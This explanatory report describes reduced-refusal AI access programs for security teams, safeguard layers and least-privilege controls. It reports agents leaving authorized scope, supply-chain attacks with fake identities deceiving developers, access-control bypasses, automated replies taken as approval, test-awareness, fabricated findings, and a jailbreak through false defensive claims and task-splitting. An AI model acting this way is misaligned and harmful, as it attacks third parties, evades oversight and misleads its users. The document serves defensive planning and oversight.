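# Operating Conditions for AI Security Tools with Relaxed Restrictions: Authorization, Least Privilege and Human Oversight

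## What relaxed restrictions change and what stays in force

Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline requests that could help someone break into a computer. They also run filters that stop many such requests before an answer reaches the user. Security professionals make the same kinds of request in their ordinary work. During 2026, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, set up programs that offer vetted security teams reduced-refusal access, meaning approved use of a model that declines fewer security requests than the public version. Approval changes what the model will help with, but it does not give the customer the right to test anyone's systems. The customer must still decide where the model runs, what it can reach and who checks its work.

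Agents do much of this work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a shell, the program that executes typed commands. Suppose a payments company has a six-person red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The team wants an agent to spend ten working days testing a staging copy of the payment application, a duplicate that handles no real payments. Authorization is permission from someone with authority over a system to test it in stated ways. Scope is what that permission covers, in this case the staging copy, the ten days and the agreed kinds of test, but not the live application. The team would run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what a program can reach or change. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would get only the permissions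 its task needs, for only as long as it needs them, such as a test account that expires on the tenth day rather than an administrator's password.

### Why a tester's request looks like an attacker's

Security work is often dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve defenders and attackers. For example, both may need an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software vulnerability. A defender may use it to prove that a suspected flaw is real and later to check that the patch closed it. Even a mild request can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could begin a responsible repair or a break-in.

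*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the steps from harmless to dangerous help can be. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors has no offensive use. Scanning it for common web vulnerabilities helps an attacker a little, because the attacker could use the resulting list. Writing an exploit for each finding does the main technical work of an attack, and searching the internet for matching targets and running the exploits against them automates nearly all of it. The payments red team would have good reason to ask for everything except that last step.

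A stated purpose does little to distinguish defenders from attackers. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests to search cloud storage for files likely to hold credentials, copy them, and then clear the audit logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but all three models refused one and complied with the other. One pair of prompts cannot establish an error rate, but it shows how easily a user can change the outcome. The researchers propose judging the technical content of a request by its likely harm and its likely value to defenders. They concede that an attacker could get around this by splitting a large operation into small requests that each look harmless. Technical content also cannot establish who owns the target. Access programs try to supply some of the missing information by checking the user.

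Models that refuse every doubtful request can block defenders too, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, and the responders wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models' guardrails blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. The responders instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on their own machines. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that proprietary American models were dangerous to rely on during an attack, though his company distributes open models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The disclosure made a narrower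 recommendation, that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own infrastructure, and expressly declined to argue against safeguards on hosted models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

### From a pilot to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let a small group of organizations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model family for security work. Anthropic's original Cyber Verification Program, meanwhile, reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.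 OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, according to The Hacker News (2026). On August 10 it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided its Daybreak program into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red, for exploit validation and security testing. On October 6 Anthropic merged its two programs into one with three tiers. Defense Access covers defensive work, Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing (attempts to break in with the owner's permission), and Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids. On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

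### The four layers

Four layers of control govern what a security team can do with such a model, and different people hold the means of changing them.

Trained refusals are part of the model itself. The developer writes a policy and trains the model on examples that follow it, so that the model learns to decline certain requests. Customers cannot remove this behavior through their account settings. To loosen it substantially, the developer has to train the model further or offer a different one.

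System-level safeguards are classifiers and filters that screen requests and responses. They run outside the model, so the provider can relax them for one customer and keep them strict for everyone else who uses the same model.

The provider uses account rules and monitoring to control who may use the service and on what terms, and to act on patterns that no single request reveals. OpenAI describes a Korean-language malware operation in which many requests, including questions about browser extensions and cryptocurrency interfaces, could have come from an ordinary programmer. The company disabled all the accounts associated with the operation.

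Operational controls are the customer's limits on who can use a tool, where and how, regardless of which requests the model itself would carry out. In the payments example, they include the sandbox, the written scope and the expiring test account.

| Layer | Who controls it | Effect of reduced-refusal access |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Provider | OpenAI loosens them in its Cyber models; Anthropic offers the same models in every tier |
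| System-level safeguards | Provider | Both companies relax them, by tier and, at OpenAI, also by model |
| Account rules and monitoring | Provider | Remain in force, with added identity and security checks |
| Operational controls | Customer | Remain the customer's responsibility |

OpenAI's two tiers originally matched the two upper rows. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explained that Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left its trained refusals in place. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the same model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. The tiers now match the rows less closely. OpenAI's current help page lists standard safeguards, the public setting, for several newer models under Daybreak Blue, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on that model require Daybreak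 Red. Even after approval, reduced refusals stay off until someone enables them. A team therefore has to check the model and the setting as well as its tier to know which safeguards apply. Some researchers complain, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails.

Anthropic mainly changes the filters around its models. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three tiers include the same model families, and the company adjusts the cyber safeguards around them. Safeguards for other fields, such as biology, stay the same. Both companies warn that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

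Customers approved for relaxed restrictions face more account requirements. OpenAI adds identity verification, account-security requirements and legal attestations. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some organizations that already hold an exemption. These measures give the provider more information about the customer, but they don't confine an agent on the customer's network. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to isolate the work from production systems and the open internet, monitor the agent's actions, and specify which systems and actions are authorized. Alex Goller, an architect at the security vendor Illumio, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*: "that enforcement lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Security vendors have a commercial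 interest in this claim, but OpenAI's advice also makes the customer responsible for this work.

Many defenders can do without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is greatest when a user can steer the model freely and falls sharply when the user receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. In Anthropic's Claude Security service, for example, Mythos scans code that the customer owns and returns findings, but the customer never prompts it. That arrangement would be too narrow for a red team that needs to try an attack, look at the result and change course.

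### How far the refusals moved

With the August release, OpenAI published the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, a test that separates the effect of the filters from the effect of training. It measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced work, including the development of exploit chains (several exploits that work in sequence), authentication bypass and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than an account should have). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

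Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards, but completions rose by only half a percentage point. On requests of this kind, almost all the remaining resistance therefore came from the model's own training, and only a differently trained model removed it. For example, one of OpenAI's sample prompts was a request for a tool to bypass the password store on Apple computers and decrypt a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol declined with and without Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.5-Cyber also declined, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. OpenAI chose the hardest requests for this test and designed Daybreak Blue for more routine defensive work, so these results don't make it useless.

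The percentages measure willingness to respond, not whether an exploit works, and OpenAI's other results give a reason to treat these separately. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal evaluation of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, a hard test of exploit development. A completion rate also does not show whether a request was authorized or whether an agent would stay within scope while carrying it out. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it on its own models and published the percentages without the number of requests behind them. The increase from 2.0% to 95.0% is far too large to be explained by minor scoring disagreements, but the decimals should not be treated as precise.

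Anthropic's own test shows how much filters can limit what the same model does. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without program access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the defensive tier, they blocked 46 of these offensive attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. That is 68%, practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. On this benchmark, Red Team Access therefore left no measurable restriction on what the model could do for the user.

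### What no tier permits

At every level of access, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that comes with a stated malicious intent. The ban on physical damage holds even in Specialized Access, whose members may test power grids and flight systems. Anthropic's general Usage Policy also applies in full. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, explains the reasoning behind the prohibitions by separating high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, from activities that almost always serve malicious ends, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk. Under that version of the program, approval could lift blocks only on the dual-use work.

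OpenAI relies more on a general rule. Its Cyber Abuse Policy, which every Daybreak user must accept, forbids using its services to facilitate "the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". The rule extends to dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorization or beyond the authorization given. In February the company had also barred trusted users from particular acts, including exfiltrating data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive testing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which bind all its users, separately prohibit breaking into another party's system and circumventing OpenAI's safeguards.

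Whether an action complies with OpenAI's rule depends largely on what the customer is authorized to test, a fact outside the conversation. The payments team's agent may try an exploit on the staging copy, but if it sends the same commands to the live application, the team has exceeded its authorization and broken the policy, even though the model may respond identically in both cases. The customer is responsible for staying within the approved scope, according to OpenAI's help page, and Daybreak approval does not authorize activity on systems that the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test.

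## Why vetting the user does not make each use safe

A provider that vets a security team learns who the applicants are and whether the work they describe is plausible. Apart from monitoring, the requirements for approved accounts concern the customer rather than any particular test. Neither the vetting nor these requirements establish whether the stated purpose is true, whether the system's owner has authorized the test, whether the approved person still controls the account, whether the agent will stay within scope, or whether its findings are correct.

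AI agents have acted outside the limits of tests run by organizations that would pass any vetting. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts that later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during its evaluations. Also that July, agents in a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI treats misuse by malicious people and unauthorized action by the model as separate routes to severe harm, and vetting users does little to prevent unauthorized action by an honest customer's agent.

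### When the stated purpose is false

Attackers can easily imitate a security professional's explanation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025, by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the report, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. To overcome Claude's trained refusals, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive testing. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking credentials, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

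Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. Operators also approved the use of stolen credentials and chose which data to take. A careful security team would require human approval at much the same points. An approval step ensures that a person has considered an action, but it doesn't protect the target when the approver is the attacker.

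The operators of GTG-1002 made their claims in prompts, whereas the 2026 access programs check who is applying. That makes the same deception harder, because a group would need a convincing company or control of an approved customer's account, but it does not guarantee that the stated purpose is true. Written authorization can expose some of the remaining cases, because anyone who doubts the document can ask the target's owner whether it is genuine. Monitoring can expose others by connecting requests that look harmless individually. GTG-1002's sustained activity did eventually trigger Anthropic's detection, but the campaign was already under way, and the company spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them.

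### Permission for each test and control of the account

An honest team can still exceed its authority. Suppose the payments company's staging application sends its test transactions to a fraud-checking service run by another firm. The company can authorize attacks on its own application, but not on the other firm's servers, however thoroughly the provider has vetted its red team. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the user's authorization, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Such a monitor needs something to compare those actions with. If the team has written down which systems it may test and who gave permission, both the monitor and the team's staff can identify the fraud-checking service as off limits.

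An approved account may also later be used by someone who should not have access, because employees change jobs and attackers steal passwords and access keys. OpenAI added protections against stolen credentials for GPT-6 Cyber. It also limits API access to Daybreak Red to approved network addresses by default, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*, a German trade-press article. A thief using another address would fail that check, but a former red-team member who had moved to another department might pass it. The customer therefore has to grant access to named people and withdraw it when their role ends.

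### How often agents leave scope

An agent may attack something it should leave alone even when the user is honest, the authorization is valid and the account is secure. OpenAI tests for this with ExploitGym Honeypot. ExploitGym is a collection of capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent proves it has exploited a vulnerability by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company selected the hardest exercises for the honeypot version and hid a second flag in a decoy, a service that belonged to the surrounding test system rather than to the assigned target. One decoy was an internal registry of software packages with a deliberate weakness. Breaking into it took substantial effort, comparable to solving one of ExploitGym's easier problems. The test shows whether an agent that keeps failing at its assigned task will attack the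 easier service without authorization.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model on which OpenAI based GPT-6 Cyber, with a different temptation. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the result of every command, so Astra could not reach a real system. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people install. In some runs, Astra created false identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

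OpenAI also tested how agents react to a refusal. In one test, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. In another, the agent had hit a barrier in its working environment, such as an access-denied error. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra. The Decoder reports that AISI, in a broader study of cyber evaluations, counted shortcuts, workarounds and prohibited actions by five OpenAI and Anthropic models. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand to catch this behavior, though it can confirm only the cheating it finds.

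| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, September release (OpenAI) | Substantial attack on a decoy | GPT-5.6 Sol 55.4%; GPT-6 Astra 0% |
| Honeypot, November release (OpenAI) | Exploiting a decoy | GPT-5.6-Cyber 5.51%; GPT-6 Cyber 0.07%, or 0% with deployment safety instructions |
| Blocked command (OpenAI) | Retrying or bypassing the block | GPT-5.6 Sol 5%; GPT-6 Astra 0% |
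| Barrier in the environment (OpenAI) | Working around the barrier | GPT-5.6 Sol 64%; GPT-6 Astra 19% |
| Simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | Completing the attack | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%; GPT-5.5 0% |
| Cyber evaluations (AISI) | Breaking the rules of the task | From 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 |

The same two models rank in opposite order in OpenAI's tests and AISI's simulation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked the decoys, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in more than half of the runs. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Skill may explain part of this difference, since AISI's percentages count completed attacks and a weaker model could try and fail. Even so, a model can stay within a boundary in one kind of task and cross it in another, so the payments team can't use any row of the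 table as the failure rate for its own work.

The honeypot results from September and November are not directly comparable either. It would be odd if the extra training that made GPT-5.6-Cyber refuse less than GPT-5.6 Sol had also cut attacks on the decoys to a tenth. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests between the two releases, which may explain the gap. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another figure from OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time".

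The honeypot may also not have been entirely new to GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a CyberScoop report that the model's training included a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, which also inspired the honeypot test. If so, the 99.93% result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. For Astra, OpenAI says it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in general but built no training environments to target this test.

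Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on outside targets in AISI's simulation. According to the system card, Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI published a baseline of 29.2% later in the month, so the two sets of results should not be combined. The thirtyfold drop in the system card's results is good evidence for writing down the scope explicitly, but two attacks still occurred, so the written scope should not be the only safeguard.

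Astra also tried to get the user's permission before acting in 81% of the cases that the system card describes, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. One such reply was an instruction to use its best judgment, which Astra sometimes treated as approval even when its written reasoning had identified the reply as probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A request for permission is useful only if the software holds the action until a person responds.

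### What a small failure rate adds up to

A small chance of leaving scope in one run matters more over a whole engagement. Suppose the payments team starts 100 runs a day for ten working days, or 1,000 in total. If every run has the same probability *p* of leaving scope and the runs are independent, the expected number of breaches in *n* runs is *np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate of 0.07%, 1,000 runs give 0.7 expected breaches and a 50% chance of at least one. At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate of 5.51%, they give about 55 expected breaches, and the chance of at least one passes 50% on the thirteenth run.

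Even an agent with a perfect test score can leave scope. If its true failure rate per run is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean record rules out only rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 500 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about six breaches in the payments team's 1,000 runs. Showing with the same confidence that an agent leaves scope less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

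This limits what can be concluded from GPT-6 Cyber's 100% result. If the 0.07% failure rate recorded without deployment instructions is a simple share of runs, it must, allowing for rounding, come from at least about 1,330 runs. If OpenAI made the same number of runs with the instructions and saw no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 0.2%. AISI's 2 failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.3%, three times the observed rate.

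### Why real use may differ

These tests probably overstate how badly agents would behave in practice. OpenAI chose the hardest problems, some of them perhaps impossible, because agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they keep failing. It ran the September honeypot without production safeguards, and AISI switched off the cyber classifiers. Most of the payments team's runs would involve easier problems and have at least some of these protections.

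The results could also be too favorable for other reasons. OpenAI's honeypot covers two planted services, so it provides little evidence about other ways of leaving scope. The calculation above also assumes that runs are independent, but the payments team's runs would share the same instructions, tools and network. A mistake in any of these could cause dozens of breaches in an afternoon after weeks without any. At the same average breach rate, this clustering makes an engagement without breaches more likely, but makes an engagement with breaches much worse.

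An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high effort and 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. The 29.2% figure would overstate the danger if Astra attacked only because it knew that the targets were fake. But AISI points to earlier incidents in which models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. The payments team's agent could make a similar mistake if it recognized that the staging copy, with its invented customers and no real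 payments, was artificial and assumed the same of a live system connected to it.

In a test closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's continuations, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user made an ordinary request for fake accounts in a staging workspace. When the normal route denied access, Astra bypassed the access control by using an administrative connection to create the accounts directly in the database. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect misbehavior that the monitor missed.

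The damage from a single breach matters as much as how often breaches happen, and it grows with a model's skill. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models had their safeguards disabled and faced no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organization. The result does suggest that an agent that goes beyond its authorized scope today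 can get further than one could a few months earlier.

Isolation and least privilege limit this damage by restricting what the agent can reach after a mistake. Human approval can stop a risky command before it runs. OpenAI still recommends sandboxing and human oversight for GPT-6 Cyber, despite the model's near-perfect honeypot score. AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, which is a reason to use these controls together.

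### When the findings are wrong

An agent can stay within scope and still give its user false results. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which slowed them down. A defender's agent could make the same kinds of errors, and the payments team could then send developers to repair a flaw that doesn't exist, or mark a real one as fixed because the agent wrongly reported that a patch had worked.

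Newer models appear to misreport less. In coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, such as false claims to have verified something, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. A security team can't work out from that ratio how many of Astra's findings are wrong. Vetting may show that the team has the expertise to judge a finding, but a human reviewer still has to reproduce the flaw, or rerun the exploit against the patch, before the company acts on the result.

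### Whether restrictions leave defenders worse off

Restrictions can hinder defenders. The best-known example is Hugging Face's experience during its July incident, and OpenAI's own tests provide another. RemoteExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities in widely used applications, such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, in a controlled environment. According to IT-Administrator, GPT-6 Astra refused every task under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber solved 95%. A vetted defender on the lower tier would have received no help of this kind in checking whether an attacker could use a published flaw. At first, only a fraction of the thousands of security professionals OpenAI counts in Daybreak could use GPT-6 Cyber instead.

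Delay also leaves flaws unrepaired. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, which its developers had already hardened with several generations of AI models. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Anthropic similarly argues in its account of GTG-1002 that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude valuable to defenders, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the case. Attackers who use unguarded open-weight models do not face this delay. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. When it strengthened its protections for industrial systems, it chose not to try to block every harmful request because that would have obstructed legitimate work.

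This is a strong argument against indiscriminate refusals and slow admission to access programs, but a much weaker one against operational controls. Once Hugging Face's responders had switched to a model on their own machines, no provider was vetting users, filtering requests or watching for misuse, so the only limits left were the responders' own. Those limits need not have slowed them much, since a model that reconstructs an attack from a log needs to read the log, but does not need internet access or the ability to change live systems.

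Operational controls hinder defenders when they are slow. GTG-1002's agents made several requests per second at their peak, and a defender who needs a manager's signature before each command will fall behind an attacker at that speed. A team can reduce the delay by preparing its authorization, accounts and sandbox before an incident, and by requiring human approval only for actions that could cause damage. For example, the tool could read a log immediately but would need a person's approval to run an exploit against a server.

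Relaxing refusals also removes some of the honest user's protection. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the kind of supply-chain attack that AISI observed with the classifiers switched off. Safeguards against malicious customers can therefore also stop a well-meaning customer's agent when it leaves scope. A team working with relaxed refusals has to replace the lost protection with its own limits.

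## Granting access to named people for a defined purpose

Most people at the payments company have no use for a model that helps write exploits. Suppose the company has 900 employees, including six on the red team and four others who administer its account with the AI provider. A support chatbot for merchants, the shops that take payments through the company, runs on the same account. Before the ten-day test begins, the company has to give the six testers reduced-refusal access without giving it to other staff or to the merchants who use the chatbot.

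### A purpose that someone can check

The company should first write down what the access is for, specifically enough that someone can later check the tool's use against it. The payments company could write that the six members of its red team, listed by name, will look for exploitable flaws in the staging copy of the payment application from January 11 to January 22, 2027, and send confirmed findings to the payments engineers. An administrator would then know whom to give access and when to end it, and anyone reading the logs would know that a request from the marketing department, or one sent in February, needs an explanation. A purpose such as "improving our security with AI" is too vague because almost any request would fit it.

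The provider needs a broader description. The participant terms in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language copy of the application page, require the customer to report any material change to what it wrote in its application, and failure to do so is a material breach of contract. A company that described only the January test would have to write to OpenAI again before the next one. It makes more sense to tell the provider about the red team's continuing work, such as authorized testing of the company's own payment software, and to keep the names and dates for each test in an internal access record.

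### The lowest tier that covers the work

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) bases access tiers on the principle that more powerful or permissive capabilities require stronger vetting, security commitments and monitoring. Customers also have reasons to request only the access they need. On a higher tier, a stolen account is more useful to a thief, and an honest team loses more of the filters that might stop its agent from going outside its authorized scope.

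The table compares the two companies' conditions in late 2026. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify its account. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Phishing-resistant forms, such as a hardware security key, work only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture anything reusable. With single sign-on (SSO), employees reach the service through their company's login system.

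| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply, and with what evidence | Users | Sign-in, network and key rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | Individuals and organizations; identity or business verification and a description of the work | Users, groups or projects that the customer enables | Hardware security key for individuals |
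| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations only; separate eligibility review | As for Blue | Enforced SSO |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red work with this model | Daybreak Red organizations that obtain a separate approval | As for Blue | Enforced SSO; by default, API requests only from approved network addresses |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Individuals and organizations; identity or business verification and a description of the work | No default limit | MFA and keys that last at most seven days; from December 15, 2026, phishing-resistant MFA and no API keys |
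| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Organizations only; proof of a security program and of offensive testing experience | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant MFA, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems and research into the most severe techniques | Organizations only; proof of authority to test such systems and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Up to 25 | Red Team rules plus SSO and managed devices with malware protection |

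Many of the company's employees need no tier. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, but developers can still use those models to review code and patch known flaws. Incident responders, who analyze malware, might need Defense Access or Daybreak Blue.

The red team needs more access because it will develop exploits and run them against the staging copy. Anthropic covers this work under Red Team Access. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and directs red teams to Daybreak Red. All Daybreak Red organizations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the team could start with that model and apply for GPT-6 Cyber only if the older one proves too weak.

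A payments company could easily apply for too high an access tier at Anthropic, because Specialized Access covers interbank transfer infrastructure. But the staging copy handles no real payments, and Anthropic states that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for that tier. Applicants must explain what they can't do under Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, with no target date for a decision.

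Review time also affects planning. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Even two weeks is as long as the payments team's whole test. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier receives it during the review, so the team could use Defense Access to prepare and note which tasks the filters block.

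### Proving who is applying

The company must first decide which account the team will use. Each Anthropic approval applies to one organization account. A company's Claude account (for the chat and coding products) is separate from its Claude Console account (for the API), so approval of one does not carry over to the other. An administrator has to submit the application and can't edit or withdraw it afterwards.

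Both companies then check that the business exists. Anthropic asks for the business's legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, an identity-verification company, which emails the contact named on the application form. OpenAI then makes its own eligibility decision, and a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

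For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of the security work itself. An in-house team can show that its company runs a security program by providing one of several kinds of proof, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report (an auditor's assessment of how well security controls worked over a period) or a paid bug bounty program at least a year old. The company also names the team and its lead, gives the team's approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It shows the team's experience through offensive security certifications, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

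These items vary in strength. An outside auditor writes the SOC 2 report, and an issuing body can confirm a tester's certification, but the redacted report comes from the applicant. The confirmation about approving tests is a promise about future conduct, so reviewers cannot check it at this stage.

Anthropic also relies on the applicant's word for several security conditions, asking it to attest to background checks and outbound network controls. Software enforces other conditions. Claude Console keeps a workspace (a separate area of the account with its own members and settings) inactive until it meets the tier's requirements, and OpenAI verifies the required security setup before an organization can use GPT-6 Cyber.

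A genuine security team can still be refused access. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed reasons that have little to do with competence, including an organization's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. These criteria address real risks of diversion, but they leave much to Anthropic's judgment. At OpenAI, support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A company that may need such a model in an emergency should therefore apply well before one occurs.

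A tester might try to avoid the wait by applying as an individual. Individual applicants can get only Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, neither of which would cover the January test. OpenAI also requires them to use Advanced Account Security, which it does not offer on company-managed accounts, so the tester would be doing company work on an account outside the administrators' control.

### Why approval leaves access off

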